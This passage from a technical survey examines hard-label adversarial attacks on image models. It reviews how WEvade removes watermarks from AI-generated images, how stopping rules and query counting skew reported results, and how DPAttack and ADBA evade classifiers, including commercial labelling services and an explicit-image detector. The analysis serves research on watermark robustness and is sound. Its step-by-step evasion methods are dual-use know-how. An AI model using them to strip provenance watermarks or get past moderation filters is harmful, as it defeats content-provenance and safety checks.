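| Gaussian blur | 0.395 | 101 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.439 | 112 |

WEvade-B-Q has a large advantage, but the comparison exaggerates it in two ways. First, the ℓ∞ size heavily penalizes blur and contrast changes. Blurring a sharp edge between black and white changes the pixels beside it by a hundred levels or more, even when the picture still looks acceptable. Raising the contrast has a similar effect on the brightest pixels. WEvade-B-Q, however, keeps whichever image has the smallest ℓ∞ size. Jiang and colleagues also compared the methods by ℓ2 size and by structural similarity (SSIM), a score meant to be closer to how people judge image quality, but only for HiDDeN on COCO.

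Second, each ordinary method used one setting for all the images, which had to be strong enough to defeat the most resistant watermark, whereas WEvade-B-Q adapted to each image. An attacker who tuned the noise strength separately for each image, with perhaps ten queries, would get an average perturbation below 0.109.

Thirty queries is less than a third of what HopSkipJump normally uses for its first gradient estimate, so the result probably comes more from the compressed start and the binary search than from gradient estimates. The ℓ∞ version caps the change to each pixel value, which suits a JPEG start particularly well. Compression changes a few pixels a lot and most pixels a little, so a cap of 8 grey levels can cut the ℓ∞ size sharply while leaving most of the damage to the watermark in place.

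More queries reduce the perturbation further. An earlier version of the paper gives these averages for HiDDeN at a threshold of 0.83:

| Query budget | Mean ℓ∞ size | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.031 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 1 |

Jiang and colleagues observe that the perturbation levels off once the budget is large enough. It could not get much smaller in practice, because 0.004 is about one grey level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

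### Comparison with plain HopSkipJump

WEvade-B-Q's perturbations were much smaller than plain HopSkipJump's on UDH and about the same size on HiDDeN. Jiang and colleagues attribute the improvement on UDH to both of their changes. Starting from random noise may put the search far from the watermarked image, and plain HopSkipJump may continue after its perturbation has begun to grow.

They also tested the two changes separately, but only on UDH with COCO images, and they report the effect of the starting point as a graph. The complete attack had a clear advantage on UDH, so this test can't show whether the compressed start helps on other watermarks. The similar results on HiDDeN suggest the compressed start doesn't help much there.

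One possible reason is that a compressed copy may not be a closer start than a noisy one. In the table of ordinary methods, Gaussian noise removed the watermark on HiDDeN with a mean ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.109, about half that of JPEG compression. This evidence is indirect, because HopSkipJump blends in a different kind of noise and WEvade-B-Q picks the mildest compression that works for each image.

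UDH may be harder to defeat with noise because its watermark is longer. At a false-positive rate below 1 in 10,000, an attacker has to corrupt only 5 of HiDDeN's 30 bits but 97 of UDH's 256. If noise has to be much stronger to corrupt that many bits, plain HopSkipJump starts farther from the watermarked image. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two watermarks differ in other ways.

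The comparison is weak evidence about whether the starting point still matters once an attack has converged, because the attacks had a limited budget and differed in both their starting points and their stopping rules. It does show that a better starting point and a better stopping rule can together make a large difference at a fixed budget, at least for one watermark.

### How the threshold affects the attack

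A lower threshold forces the attacker to corrupt more bits, because an image escapes only when its accuracy falls to the threshold or below. It also makes the detector flag more unmarked images. For a 30-bit watermark and a double-tail detector:

| Threshold | Bits the attacker must corrupt | Unmarked images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | about 1 in a million |
| 25/30 | 5 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 1.6% |
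| 0.6 | 12 | 20% |

As expected, WEvade-B-Q's perturbations grew as Jiang and colleagues lowered the detection threshold. But a provider can't gain much protection this way with a 30-bit watermark, because a detector that flags a fifth of unmarked images is useless. A longer watermark allows a lower threshold at the same false-positive rate, but each bit may be easier to corrupt because the encoder has to fit more bits into the same faint signal.

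WEvade-B-Q needed perturbations of similar size against the single-tail and double-tail detectors. The attack ends near the upper threshold, with about 25 of 30 bits matching, so it doesn't come near the lower one.

### Comparison with full access to the decoder

WEvade-W-II takes a different approach. The attacker doesn't know the true watermark, but a string of random bits will match about half of it, whatever it is. The attack therefore draws a random target string and changes the image until the decoder returns that string:

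1. Choose a limit $r$ on the ℓ∞ size.
2. Follow the decoder's gradient to make its outputs more like the target string, scaling the perturbation back whenever it exceeds $r$. Continue for up to 5,000 steps, or until at least 99% of the decoded bits match the target. For a 30-bit watermark this means all of them.
3. If the target string appears, try a smaller $r$; otherwise try a larger one. Use binary search to find the smallest $r$ that works.

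The attack doesn't use the threshold. Its probability of evading a double-tail detector is at least

$$2P\big(\lfloor(\tau - \epsilon)n\rfloor\big) - 1,$$

where $n$ is the number of bits, $\epsilon$ is the share of target bits that may be wrong (0.01 here) and $P(t)$ is the probability of at most $t$ heads in $n$ coin tosses. For 30 bits this gives 99.97% at a threshold of 25/30 but only 64% at 0.6, because a random string may by chance match too many or too few of the true bits.

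At high thresholds such as 0.9, WEvade-B-Q had smaller perturbations than WEvade-W-II, even though it receives only the detector's yes-or-no decisions. It can stop after corrupting 3 of the 30 bits, while WEvade-W-II always overwrites about 15. At 0.6, WEvade-B-Q has to corrupt 12 bits with much less information, and its perturbations were larger. An attacker with the decoder who also knew the true watermark and the threshold could target exactly the number of bits needed, so the comparison is not evidence that access to decisions alone is as good as full access.

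### The surrogate-based variant

WEvade-B-S is a transfer attack, so it needs no queries. The attacker trains their own encoder and decoder with the same watermarking algorithm, possibly on different images, and runs WEvade-W-II against that decoder.

Perturbing images to fool a surrogate decoder mostly failed to fool the real one. The evasion rate fell to 0 as Jiang and colleagues lowered the threshold, because the two decoders return dissimilar watermarks for the same image. Each decoder learns its own way of reading bits from an image, so a perturbation that changes the surrogate's bits may leave most of the real decoder's bits intact.

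Their theory shows how much the attack depends on the two decoders agreeing. If the decoders agree on at least a share $\beta$ of the bits, the probability of evading a single-tail detector is at least

$$P\big(\lfloor(\tau + \beta - \epsilon - 1)n\rfloor\big).$$

The general version multiplies this guarantee by the probability that the decoders agree that well. With 30 bits and a threshold of 25/30, the guarantee is 99% if the decoders agree on 90% of the bits, but only 18% if they agree on 60%. Two unrelated decoders would agree on about half the bits. *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* later replaced the single surrogate with several.

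An attacker using a surrogate also can't tell whether the attack has succeeded, whereas WEvade-B-Q checks every image it keeps against the real detector. This check is the main benefit of the queries.

### Adversarially trained watermarks

Adversarial training makes a watermark more robust by altering each watermarked image after the encoder and training the decoder to recover the watermark from the altered image. Jiang and colleagues picked the alteration at random from JPEG compression at qualities from 10 to 100, noise, blur, changes of brightness and contrast, their own WEvade-W-II attack, and no alteration.

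This made every attack harder but stopped none of them. WEvade-W-II evaded the detector as often as before but needed larger perturbations. WEvade-B-Q needed more queries to reduce the perturbation to a given size, though in the earlier version of the paper, 2,000 queries were still enough to find a small one. Ordinary processing also had to be stronger to evade the detector, and in some of the examples it visibly degraded the image.

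The training, however, reduced HiDDeN's average bitwise accuracy on unattacked watermarked images to about 0.87, or 26.1 bits out of 30. A detector that needs 26 matches would presumably miss many of these images, and at a threshold of 0.95 it missed 99.6% of them. An attacker hardly needs to change an image that the detector already misses, so including such images in an average makes the perturbation look smaller than it is for images the detector catches.

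Adversarial training gives no guarantee against attacks that the training didn't include. Jiang and colleagues attribute their attack's success to the lack of a provable guarantee. The 2024 follow-up, *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, provides such a guarantee through randomized smoothing. The detector adds random noise to many copies of the image, decodes each copy and takes the median bitwise accuracy. A small perturbation can shift this median only by a limited amount, so the designers can calculate how far it could fall under any attack of a given ℓ2 size.

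With smoothing, the detector missed almost no images at JPEG qualities from 99 down to 20, so the compressed start would nearly always need quality 10 or less. The query-based attack still evaded the smoothed detector every time, by construction, but its perturbations were larger for the same number of queries.

The guarantee covers only very small perturbations. With the paper's settings (noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence), it can't cover perturbations with an ℓ2 size above about 0.3, which on a 128 × 128 colour image is a typical change of about a third of a grey level per pixel value. WEvade-B-Q's perturbations at 1,000 queries have an ℓ∞ size of 0.009, so their ℓ2 size could be as large as 2. The measured improvement against the attack is therefore better evidence for smoothing than the guarantee is.

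### The Stable Diffusion watermark

Jiang and colleagues also attacked the invisible watermark that Stable Diffusion used at the time. An open-source program adds this watermark without using a neural network. The program separates the image into frequency bands, divides some of the bands into blocks and adjusts certain coefficients in each block to encode the watermark's bits.

JPEG compression at a quality of about 80 was enough to defeat this watermark. Many people save photographs at similar settings, so the watermark can disappear without anyone attacking it. In this case, an attacker gains little from a clever search except a smaller perturbation.

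### What the results depend on

The test images were 128 × 128 pixels, which is 49,152 values in colour. An image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, a common size for image generators, has 64 times as many. With the same number of queries per gradient estimate, the cosine between HopSkipJump's estimate and the true direction would be about an eighth as large. The attack could therefore need many more queries to reach a given quality on full-size images. Finding the compressed starting image takes at most seven queries at any size.

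The watermarks were also weak by the standards of 2026. HiDDeN dates from 2018, UDH and the program behind Stable Diffusion's watermark date from 2020, and later watermarks survive much heavier processing. Thirty queries were enough for a change of 8 grey levels with HiDDeN on small images, but that is little evidence of what a newer watermark would require.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ℓ∞ and similar measures only approximate the effect on visual quality, so a mean of 0.032 doesn't guarantee that every altered image looks untouched.

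Finally, the attacker has to run a new search for every image. WEvade-B-Q produces a perturbation for one image, whereas the sensitivity attack of 1998 revealed a secret pattern that could be reused. At 30 queries per image, removing the watermark from 1,000 images takes 30,000 queries, and a provider that runs the detector as an online service receives all of them.

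## Stopping rules and their effect on the perturbation

Once a hard-label attack has a starting point, it can stop at any moment and still return a successful image. Whoever runs it therefore has to decide when to stop, and the decision affects both the number of queries and the perturbation size that a study reports. Attacks published since 2017 use four main rules:

| Rule | Example | The search ends when |
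|---|---|---|
| Spent budget | HopSkipJump | the attacker has used a set number of queries |
| Preset limit | RayS, ADBA | the perturbation is no larger than a chosen $\epsilon$ |
| Vanishing steps | Boundary Attack | the inward steps have shrunk to almost nothing |
| Patience | WEvade-B-Q | too many iterations in a row have brought no improvement |

### Budgets and preset limits

Chen and colleagues report HopSkipJump's median perturbation at fixed query counts. A single median of this kind doesn't show whether the perturbation was still shrinking when the queries ran out.

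The problem is worse with small query budgets. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) compares its method with HopSkipJump at 500 queries per image, or 300 for one CIFAR-10 classifier. The settings allow HopSkipJump up to 100 iterations, but its first iteration on a CIFAR-10 image takes about 120 queries, so 300 queries allow at most two. The comparison fairly tests what HopSkipJump can do with 300 queries, but it provides little information about the smallest perturbation that would fool the classifier.

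Stopping at a preset size limit suits an attacker who only needs a perturbation within that limit. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) describes an attack that changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. The code was released in two versions with different stopping rules, and the version for single images stops by default as soon as the perturbation's ℓ∞ size is at or below the limit $\epsilon$. The size it returns is often just under the limit, in which case it depends more on the choice of $\epsilon$ than on the classifier.

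The batch version continues until every image has used its query budget. For each image, it then returns the number of queries at which the perturbation first fell below $\epsilon$ and the perturbation size at the end of the run. With $\epsilon = 0.031$, if an image's perturbation falls below the threshold after 900 queries and reaches 0.018 after 10,000, the code returns 900 and 0.018. Anyone who reads these numbers as a pair will think 900 queries were enough to reach 0.018.

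Measuring accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit instead of average perturbation size can also change which classifier looks more robust. Chen and Gu publish a ranking of defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, based on 40,000 queries per image. The training method WAR comes first, with an average perturbation of 0.0480, and RST comes second, with 0.0465. At a fixed limit of 0.031, the order reverses, with 64.6% accuracy under attack for RST and 63.2% for WAR. RST also classifies more of the unaltered images correctly, which helps it in the second comparison.

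An attacker who uses the whole query budget and saves the intermediate results can later compute the success rate for any perturbation limit. Chen and colleagues plotted the success rate against a range of limits. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's perturbations were within 8 grey levels for about 70% of images after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach that rate. They multiply the original accuracy by the share of failed attacks to get the accuracy under attack, so a 70% success rate would reduce a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 27%.

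### Vanishing steps and patience

The other two rules are meant to stop the search when further queries would achieve little. When the Boundary Attack's steps have shrunk almost to zero, there is good evidence that no short move from the current image will help, but the boundary may still come closer to the original somewhere else. The attack also needed over a million queries per image to satisfy this rule. The attacker has to choose how small a step counts as zero, and a looser threshold ends the search sooner with a larger perturbation.

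A simpler rule, patience, stops the attack after a set number of iterations in a row without improvement. This can end a search that is still improving slowly. If each iteration late in a search has a 10% chance of beating the best result so far, the probability of six failures in a row is $0.9^6$, or 53%. If the chance is 30%, the probability is 12%.

The effect of a given patience also depends on the attack. *SurFree* (2021) plots the ℓ2 size against the number of queries for one image, and the curves for HopSkipJump and two other attacks have long flat stretches where the attacks are estimating gradients. A rule that stopped after 100 queries without improvement would end HopSkipJump during its first estimate, so the rule has to count whole iterations. But six failed iterations take only a handful of queries in the Boundary Attack, and well over 1,000 in HopSkipJump on a 128 × 128 image.

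### Returning the best result or the last one

WEvade-B-Q combines patience with a budget. The pseudocode by Jiang and colleagues goes as follows once the attack has a starting image:

1. Record the starting perturbation as the best so far, and set the count of failures to 0.
2. If the queries used do not exceed the budget and the failures do not exceed the patience, run an iteration of HopSkipJump from the current image. Otherwise go to step 4.
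3. If the new perturbation has a smaller ℓ∞ size than the best so far, record it and reset the failures to 0. If not, add 1 to the failures. Return to step 2.
4. Return the best perturbation on record.

The default patience is 5 and the default budget is 2,000 queries. The attack continues while the count of consecutive failures is 5 or less, so it stops after the sixth.

In step 2, HopSkipJump continues from the newest image, even if an earlier one was better. The record therefore has no effect on the search, and the stopping rule only decides where the sequence of images ends. Let $p_k$ be the perturbation size after iteration $k$, with $p_0$ for the starting image. An attack that stops after iteration $T$ returns

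$$m_T = \min(p_0, p_1, \dots, p_T).$$

If an attack returns the smallest perturbation found in any iteration, a longer run with the same random draws never returns a larger one. Plain HopSkipJump instead returns the perturbation from the last iteration, $p_T$, which can be larger than the one from the iteration before.

Here is an invented run of seven iterations, with a patience of 2:

| Iteration | ℓ∞ size | Best so far | Failures in a row | Increases in a row |
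|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |

The pseudocode stops after iteration 6 and returns a perturbation of 0.035. This is larger than the 0.031 the attacker would have got by keeping the record but not stopping early. It is smaller than the 0.039 from an attack that returns its last step and runs out of queries after iteration 4.

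In the paper's main text, the attack instead stops when the perturbation has grown in several consecutive iterations. In the example, the perturbation shrinks in iterations 5 and 6, though not below 0.035. It never grows twice in a row, so under this rule the run continues to 0.031. The pseudocode will usually stop sooner than the rule in the text, because it counts not only every increase but also decreases that don't beat the best size so far.

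Jiang and colleagues claim that early stopping reduces both the perturbation and the number of queries. It saves queries whenever it ends a run before the query budget is used up. It reduces the perturbation only in comparison with an attack that returns the result of its last step, and even then the reduction comes from keeping the smallest perturbation found so far. An attacker who keeps the smallest perturbation and uses the whole budget gets one at least as small as with early stopping.

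Their test of early stopping doesn't separate its effect from that of keeping a record of the best result. They ran it only for UDH and present the result as a graph without numerical values. They conclude that early stopping contributes to the attack's advantage, but don't say what the version without it returned. If it returned its last step, the test measured both effects together. If it returned its best result, stopping early could not have improved the same run, so any advantage must have come from different random draws.

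Jiang and colleagues attribute the lack of gain over plain HopSkipJump on HiDDeN to a simpler decision boundary. Such a boundary would also make increases in the perturbation rarer, so the record would have little to correct.

Early stopping can still indirectly reduce perturbations if the attacker uses the saved queries elsewhere. Suppose an attacker has 200,000 queries for 100 images, and half the searches stall and stop after 1,000 queries each. That frees 50,000 queries, which gives each of the other 50 images 3,000 queries instead of 2,000. The attacker could also use the freed queries to retry a stalled image from a new starting point. A test that compares one run with and without early stopping doesn't measure this benefit.

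### How many iterations a budget allows

HopSkipJump's published settings determine roughly how far a given budget goes. A 128 × 128 colour image has $d = 49{,}152$ pixel values. In the ℓ∞ version, the binary search continues until the interval is shorter than $1/d^2$ of the line, which takes 32 queries. (The ℓ2 version stops at $1/d^{1.5}$, after 24.) Iteration $t$ then uses $100\sqrt{t}$ queries for the gradient estimate and at least one to check the step:

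| Iteration | Binary search | Gradient estimate | Step check | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 100 | 1 | 133 |
| 2 | 32 | 141 | 1 | 307 |
| 4 | 32 | 200 | 1 | 746 |
| 6 | 32 | 244 | 1 | 1,279 |
| 8 | 32 | 282 | 1 | 1,891 |
| 9 | 32 | 300 | 1 | 2,224 |

The default budget of 2,000 queries therefore allows eight complete iterations. WEvade-B-Q checks its budget only before each iteration, so it would start a ninth and finish at about 2,224 queries. It also doesn't count the queries (at most seven) that it uses to find the compressed starting image.

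An overshoot of 11% hardly matters, but the same rule has a much larger effect on small budgets. Jiang and colleagues report a mean ℓ∞ size of 0.032 at a budget of 30 queries, which with these settings is too few to finish even the first binary search. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The attack may have exceeded its budget. Read literally, the pseudocode runs one complete iteration, or about 133 queries, for any budget below that number. Budgets of 30 and 50 would then give the same result apart from chance, and the reported means are indeed close, at 0.032 for 30 queries and 0.031 for 50 in an earlier version of the paper.
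- The attack may have used much smaller batches. An ℓ2 binary search takes 24 queries, which leaves enough for a batch of five random vectors and one step check. Five vectors give a gradient estimate with an expected cosine of only 0.008, so almost all of the improvement would come from the compressed start and the binary search.
- The binary search may have been coarser than in the published settings, and taken perhaps ten queries.

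The paper gives neither HopSkipJump's batch size nor the norm in which it searched, so these explanations remain open until someone checks the settings in the released code. Until then, the stated 30 queries are best read as a nominal budget. If the first explanation is right, the attack made as many as 140 queries per image, including those for the compressed start, which is still few but more than four times the stated number.

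The batch size also determines whether patience has any effect. With the published batches, a patience of 5 can save queries only if no iteration after the second improves on the record, because six failures must occur before the ninth iteration begins. Early stopping would therefore seldom take effect at the default budget, and the record would account for nearly all of the gain over an attack that returns its last step. With a first batch of five and the ℓ2 version, 2,000 queries would allow about 42 iterations. Patience could then have a large effect, especially because noisier gradient estimates make failures more common.

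The WEvade-B-Q pseudocode is also ambiguous about how it calls HopSkipJump, because it passes the current image but not the iteration number. If every call behaves like a first iteration, the batch size stays at 100, which allows about 15 iterations. In that case, the step length also equals the current distance to the original image instead of shrinking over time, and long steps are more likely to increase the perturbation.

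RayS also finishes its current binary search before it checks the budget, but on a CIFAR-10 image this adds at most about 16 queries to a budget of thousands.

### Which queries count

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) counts only the queries that the classifier flags as forbidden, since a security system may react to these and ignore the rest. The paper allows each attack up to 1,000 flagged queries per image and reports the median perturbation after a given number of them.

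About half of HopSkipJump's test images near the boundary get flagged, so 1,000 flagged queries correspond to roughly 2,000 in total. For other attacks, the gap between total and flagged queries can be far larger. An attacker can use a binary search to locate the boundary on the line between the original and an unflagged image. Locating it to within a thousandth of the line's length takes 10 queries, and about half of them get flagged. The attacker could instead start from the unflagged image and move towards the original a thousandth of the line at a time until the classifier flags an image. This can take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one gets flagged.

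*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* replaces the binary searches in RayS with line searches. Against a commercial detector of sexually explicit images, an attack designed to avoid flags needed fewer than half as many flagged queries to reach the same perturbation size. The right measure is flagged queries if the operator bans users for repeated violations, or total queries if it charges users for every upload or limits their uploads.

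### Searching in one norm and reporting in another

A perturbation can get smaller in one norm while it gets larger in another. For an image with two pixel values, put the original at (0, 0) and let the boundary be the line $3x + y = 3$. The nearest point in ℓ2 is (0.90, 0.30), while the nearest in ℓ∞ is (0.75, 0.75). An ℓ2 attack that begins at the second point and moves along the boundary to the first goes through these stages:

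| Point on the boundary | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.75) | 1.061 | 0.75 |
| (0.80, 0.60) | 1.000 | 0.80 |
| (0.85, 0.45) | 0.962 | 0.85 |
| (0.90, 0.30) | 0.949 | 0.90 |

Every step reduces the ℓ2 size of the perturbation but increases its ℓ∞ size. The gradient estimate has no error here, so more queries wouldn't help. A study that reported ℓ∞ sizes from this attack would show the perturbation growing by 20% as the search converged. If the attack kept a record of the point with the smallest ℓ∞ size and used a patience of 2, it would stop at the fourth point and return the first.

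The ℓ2 size of a perturbation can be anything from 1 to $\sqrt{d}$ times its ℓ∞ size, so the two norms can diverge much further in larger images. For a 128 × 128 colour image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 222. Keeping a record of the smallest perturbation found so far in the reported norm prevents the attacker from returning a worse image than they already had, but it doesn't steer the search towards smaller perturbations in that norm.

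WEvade-B-Q may have been affected by a mismatch between the norm HopSkipJump searches in and the norm used to compare perturbation sizes. The attack normally compares ℓ∞ sizes in step 3 to decide which image to keep and when to stop. To produce ℓ2 results, Jiang and colleagues changed this comparison to ℓ2, but they mention no change to HopSkipJump itself. If they changed nothing else, HopSkipJump searched in the same norm both times, so the search and the comparison used different norms in one of the two sets of results. This mismatch could have caused some of the increases in perturbation size that triggered early stopping.

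RayS avoids the problem, although its code measures distance along a direction in ℓ2 and reports the result in ℓ∞. It changes every pixel value by the same amount, so before the code clips values to the valid range, the ℓ2 size is exactly $\sqrt{d}$ times the ℓ∞ size, and reducing one reduces the other.

### What a study has to state

For readers to compare its perturbation sizes with those of another study, a study has to give:

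- the norm it reports and the norm in which the attack searched, along with the image dimensions and the pixel scale. HiDDeN works on a scale from −1 to 1, for example, so Jiang and colleagues halve its perturbations to express them as a share of the full range;
- the starting point and the number of queries used to find it;
- whether the attack returns its best result or its last;
- the stopping rule with all its settings, including whether patience counts failures to beat the best or increases from one iteration to the next;
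- the number of queries each run actually used, and whether the count includes all queries or only flagged ones;
- whether the average is a mean or a median, and how it treats images on which the attack found no starting point.

A graph of the size of the smallest perturbation found so far against the number of queries, for runs that use the whole budget, would be more useful than any single number. Readers could see the size reached at any budget, the number of queries needed to get within any size limit, and whether the perturbation was still shrinking at the end. Researchers could also use the same runs to work out what a patience rule would have returned, without querying the classifier again.

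## 2024 to 2026: better starting directions and cheaper searches

Several attacks published since 2024 stop as soon as the perturbation is under a preset limit, so their papers report success rates at small query budgets instead of final perturbation sizes. These attacks improve on earlier ones by starting in a direction that reaches the boundary sooner and by using fewer queries for each step of the search. Measuring how much each change contributes requires varying one while keeping the other fixed, which only some of the papers do.

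### Searching over sign patterns

Under an ℓ∞ limit, if the boundary is flat, it is best to change every pixel value by the full amount, and the attacker only has to choose whether each value goes up or down. A sign pattern $s$ records these choices as a list of +1s and −1s. If $w_i$ is the effect of pixel value $i$ on the margin, and the margin has to rise by $b$ to reach the boundary, the distance along a pattern is

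$$g(s) = \frac{b}{\sum_i w_i s_i}.$$

The distance is smallest when each $s_i$ has the same sign as $w_i$, so the best pattern is the sign of the gradient. The fast gradient sign method, a simple white-box attack, computes this pattern directly.

Finding a useful pattern by random guessing takes far too many tries. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of random patterns needed for a 50% chance that at least one has a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the gradient. For a small CIFAR-10 image, the bound is about 15 trillion. The bound is loose, but a normal approximation still gives about 47 million.

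RayS flips whole blocks of signs instead. It starts with +1 everywhere, which simply brightens the image, and finds the distance to the boundary by binary search. It then flips the signs in one half of the image's pixel values, then the other half, then each quarter, and so on, and keeps a flip only if it shortens the distance. Suppose an image has eight pixel values, with effects of (4, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, 3, 2), and $b$ is 1.8:

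| Values flipped | $\sum w_i s_i$ | Distance | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 0.150 | start |
| 1 to 4 | −8 | never reaches the boundary | no |
| 5 to 8 | 8 | 0.225 | no |
| 1 and 2 | −2 | never reaches the boundary | no |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 0.300 | no |
| 5 and 6 | 18 | 0.100 | yes |
| 7 and 8 | 8 | 0.225 | no |

As in Sign-OPT, one query at the best distance so far is enough to reject a bad flip. Only the flip of values 5 and 6 also needs a binary search, and it gives the best possible pattern. Flipping values 5 to 8 together failed because two of them should go down and the other two should stay up, an effect Liu and colleagues call gain cancellation.

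ADBA avoids most of the binary searches. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately and queries both patterns at the best distance so far. If only one gets the wanted decision, ADBA adopts it without measuring its distance. If both do, ADBA shortens the distance in at most about eight steps until one fails. For example, suppose the patterns' true distances to the boundary are 0.10 and 0.13, and the trial distance falls from 0.20 to 0.16 to 0.12. The second pattern fails at 0.12, so ADBA keeps the first and records its distance as 0.12, although its boundary is at 0.10.

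Liu and colleagues compared the two attacks with their own, DPAttack, on a ResNet-50 and 200 ImageNet images. An attack succeeded if it found an untargeted perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of at most 0.05, or about 13 grey levels:

| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 200 | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
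| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RayS and ADBA start from the same pattern, so ADBA leads because its search uses fewer queries. Its lead is over 20 percentage points at 100 queries and 4 points at 1,000.

### DPAttack's starting direction

DPAttack replaces the all-ones pattern with one based on the image's own frequencies:

1. Separate the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, divide each into square blocks (8 × 8 pixels, for example) and convert every block into frequencies with a cosine transform, as JPEG does.
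2. For each frequency, measure how much its strength varies from block to block.
3. Add random noise to each frequency in proportion to this variation.
4. Convert the result back into pixels and record whether each pixel value went up or down.

The attacker can do all this on their own computer. On the ResNet-50, the boundary was much closer along this pattern than along the usual starts:

| Starting direction | Mean ℓ∞ distance | Mean ℓ2 distance |
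|---|---|---|
| All ones, as in RayS | 0.518 | 147.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 49.4 |
| Image from another class | 0.362 | 55.2 |
| Random coloured squares | 0.091 | 35.1 |
| Image frequencies (DPAttack) | 0.078 | 28.9 |

The ℓ∞ column exaggerates the advantage over Gaussian noise, because a few extreme values determine the ℓ∞ size of Gaussian noise, whereas a sign pattern changes every value equally. In ℓ2, the frequency-based start is closer by a factor of 1.7, compared with 4.7 in ℓ∞. Liu and colleagues also list a separate distance of 0.354 for ADBA's start, although they describe that start as the same all-ones pattern that RayS uses. They may have measured the distance after ADBA's first few steps.

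They chose this start because classifiers seemed most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most within images. To test this, they added noise to one frequency at a time in 1,000 images and measured how much the classifier's loss rose. For a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, sensitivity and variation had a correlation of 0.81 in the brightness channel. For the ResNet-50, the correlation was only 0.03 in that channel, although it was above 0.9 in the two colour channels. The classifiers were most sensitive to brightness, so unless the 0.03 is a misprint, the explanation seems to fail for the ResNet-50, even though the start worked so well on it.

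Liu and colleagues also claim to prove that the starting pattern is, on average, positively aligned with the true gradient sign, but their proof assumes that the noise is positively correlated with a stand-in for the gradient. The attacker draws the noise without knowing the gradient, and every draw is as likely as the same draw with all signs reversed. These two draws have opposite alignments, so the average alignment is zero, as it is for ordinary noise.

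Choosing the right frequencies also strengthens the alignment between the noise and the gradient, whether it is positive or negative. If the gradient lies entirely within a tenth of the frequencies, the cosine between it and noise limited to those frequencies is typically about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as large in magnitude as with unrestricted noise. Half the draws point the wrong way, but an attacker who tries several can discard those. DPAttack tries one for each block size. This could also explain why Liu and colleagues measured a higher alignment for their start than for any other.

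In these trials, choosing a block size takes about 15 queries on ordinary models and 25 on adversarially trained ones, and DPAttack then compares the result with a pattern of coloured squares. With a budget of 10 queries, the complete start never succeeded. A version with a fixed block size succeeded on 37% of images with 10 queries, but Liu and colleagues used the block size with the highest average success rate across budgets. An attacker would have to find that size first, and the 10 queries don't include that search.

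### A search that follows the starting pattern

RayS and ADBA divide the list of pixel values into equal blocks. DPAttack's starting pattern consists of runs of neighbouring values with the same sign. Equal blocks would split these runs, so DPAttack treats each run as a unit. It groups the runs, flips large groups first and then smaller ones, and compares the resulting patterns in pairs, much as ADBA does. When only one pattern of a pair succeeds, DPAttack compares that pattern with a stored one that succeeded earlier.

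This leaves far fewer units to flip. An ImageNet image has about 150,000 pixel values, but with blocks of 8 × 8 pixels the starting pattern has about 11,000 runs, so an average run covers about 14 values. Flipping a run works well if the gradient has the same sign across all or nearly all of it.

Liu and colleagues' own measurements cast doubt on this condition. Among the 2% of gradient values with the largest magnitude, stretches with a constant sign were only about one value long in convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, and about two in ViTs. A run of 14 values would usually contain several such stretches, with different signs. In their theory, the search is efficient because each stretch touches only about one run. But a stretch of one value can't touch more than one run, so this count doesn't show whether the run has the right sign. The experiments are better evidence for the search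 than the theory is.

### Separating the start from the search

Liu and colleagues tested each start with each search, at 500 queries per image:

| Model | Start | ADBA's search | DPAttack's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | All ones | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| ViT | DPAttack's | 77.0% | 85.5% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 | All ones | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 | DPAttack's | 37.0% | 50.5% |

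The new start, used with ADBA's search, gained 1.5 points on the ViT (three images out of 200) and lost 8 points on the adversarially trained network. The new search, used with the all-ones start, gained nothing, because that pattern is a single run and DPAttack has to divide it into equal blocks as ADBA does. Together, the two changes gained 10 points on the ViT and 5.5 on the adversarially trained network. The gain at this budget therefore can't be divided between the start and the search, because each depends on the other.

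At smaller budgets, the new start accounts for nearly all of the improvement. When Liu and colleagues replaced DPAttack's search with ADBA's on the ViT but kept the new start, the success rate fell by only 0.5 points at 50 queries and did not change at 100, but it fell by 11 points at 300 and by 2.5 at 5,000. The search matters most at intermediate budgets, because a hundred queries leave little room to search and several thousand are enough for even a slower search to succeed.

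On the ViT, the start gives a 10-point gain over the all-ones start that ADBA uses. Liu and colleagues attribute a 15-point gain to it because they compare it with a start from Gaussian noise, which ADBA doesn't use.

DPAttack also did better than ADBA with few queries on four commercial image-labelling services. It got between 75% and 100% of images under the 0.05 limit, compared with 33% to 83% for ADBA, and its successful attacks took a median of 21 to 23 queries. Adversarial training reduced its lead considerably. With 1,000 queries on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images and ADBA on 45.0%.

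### Edges first in targeted attacks

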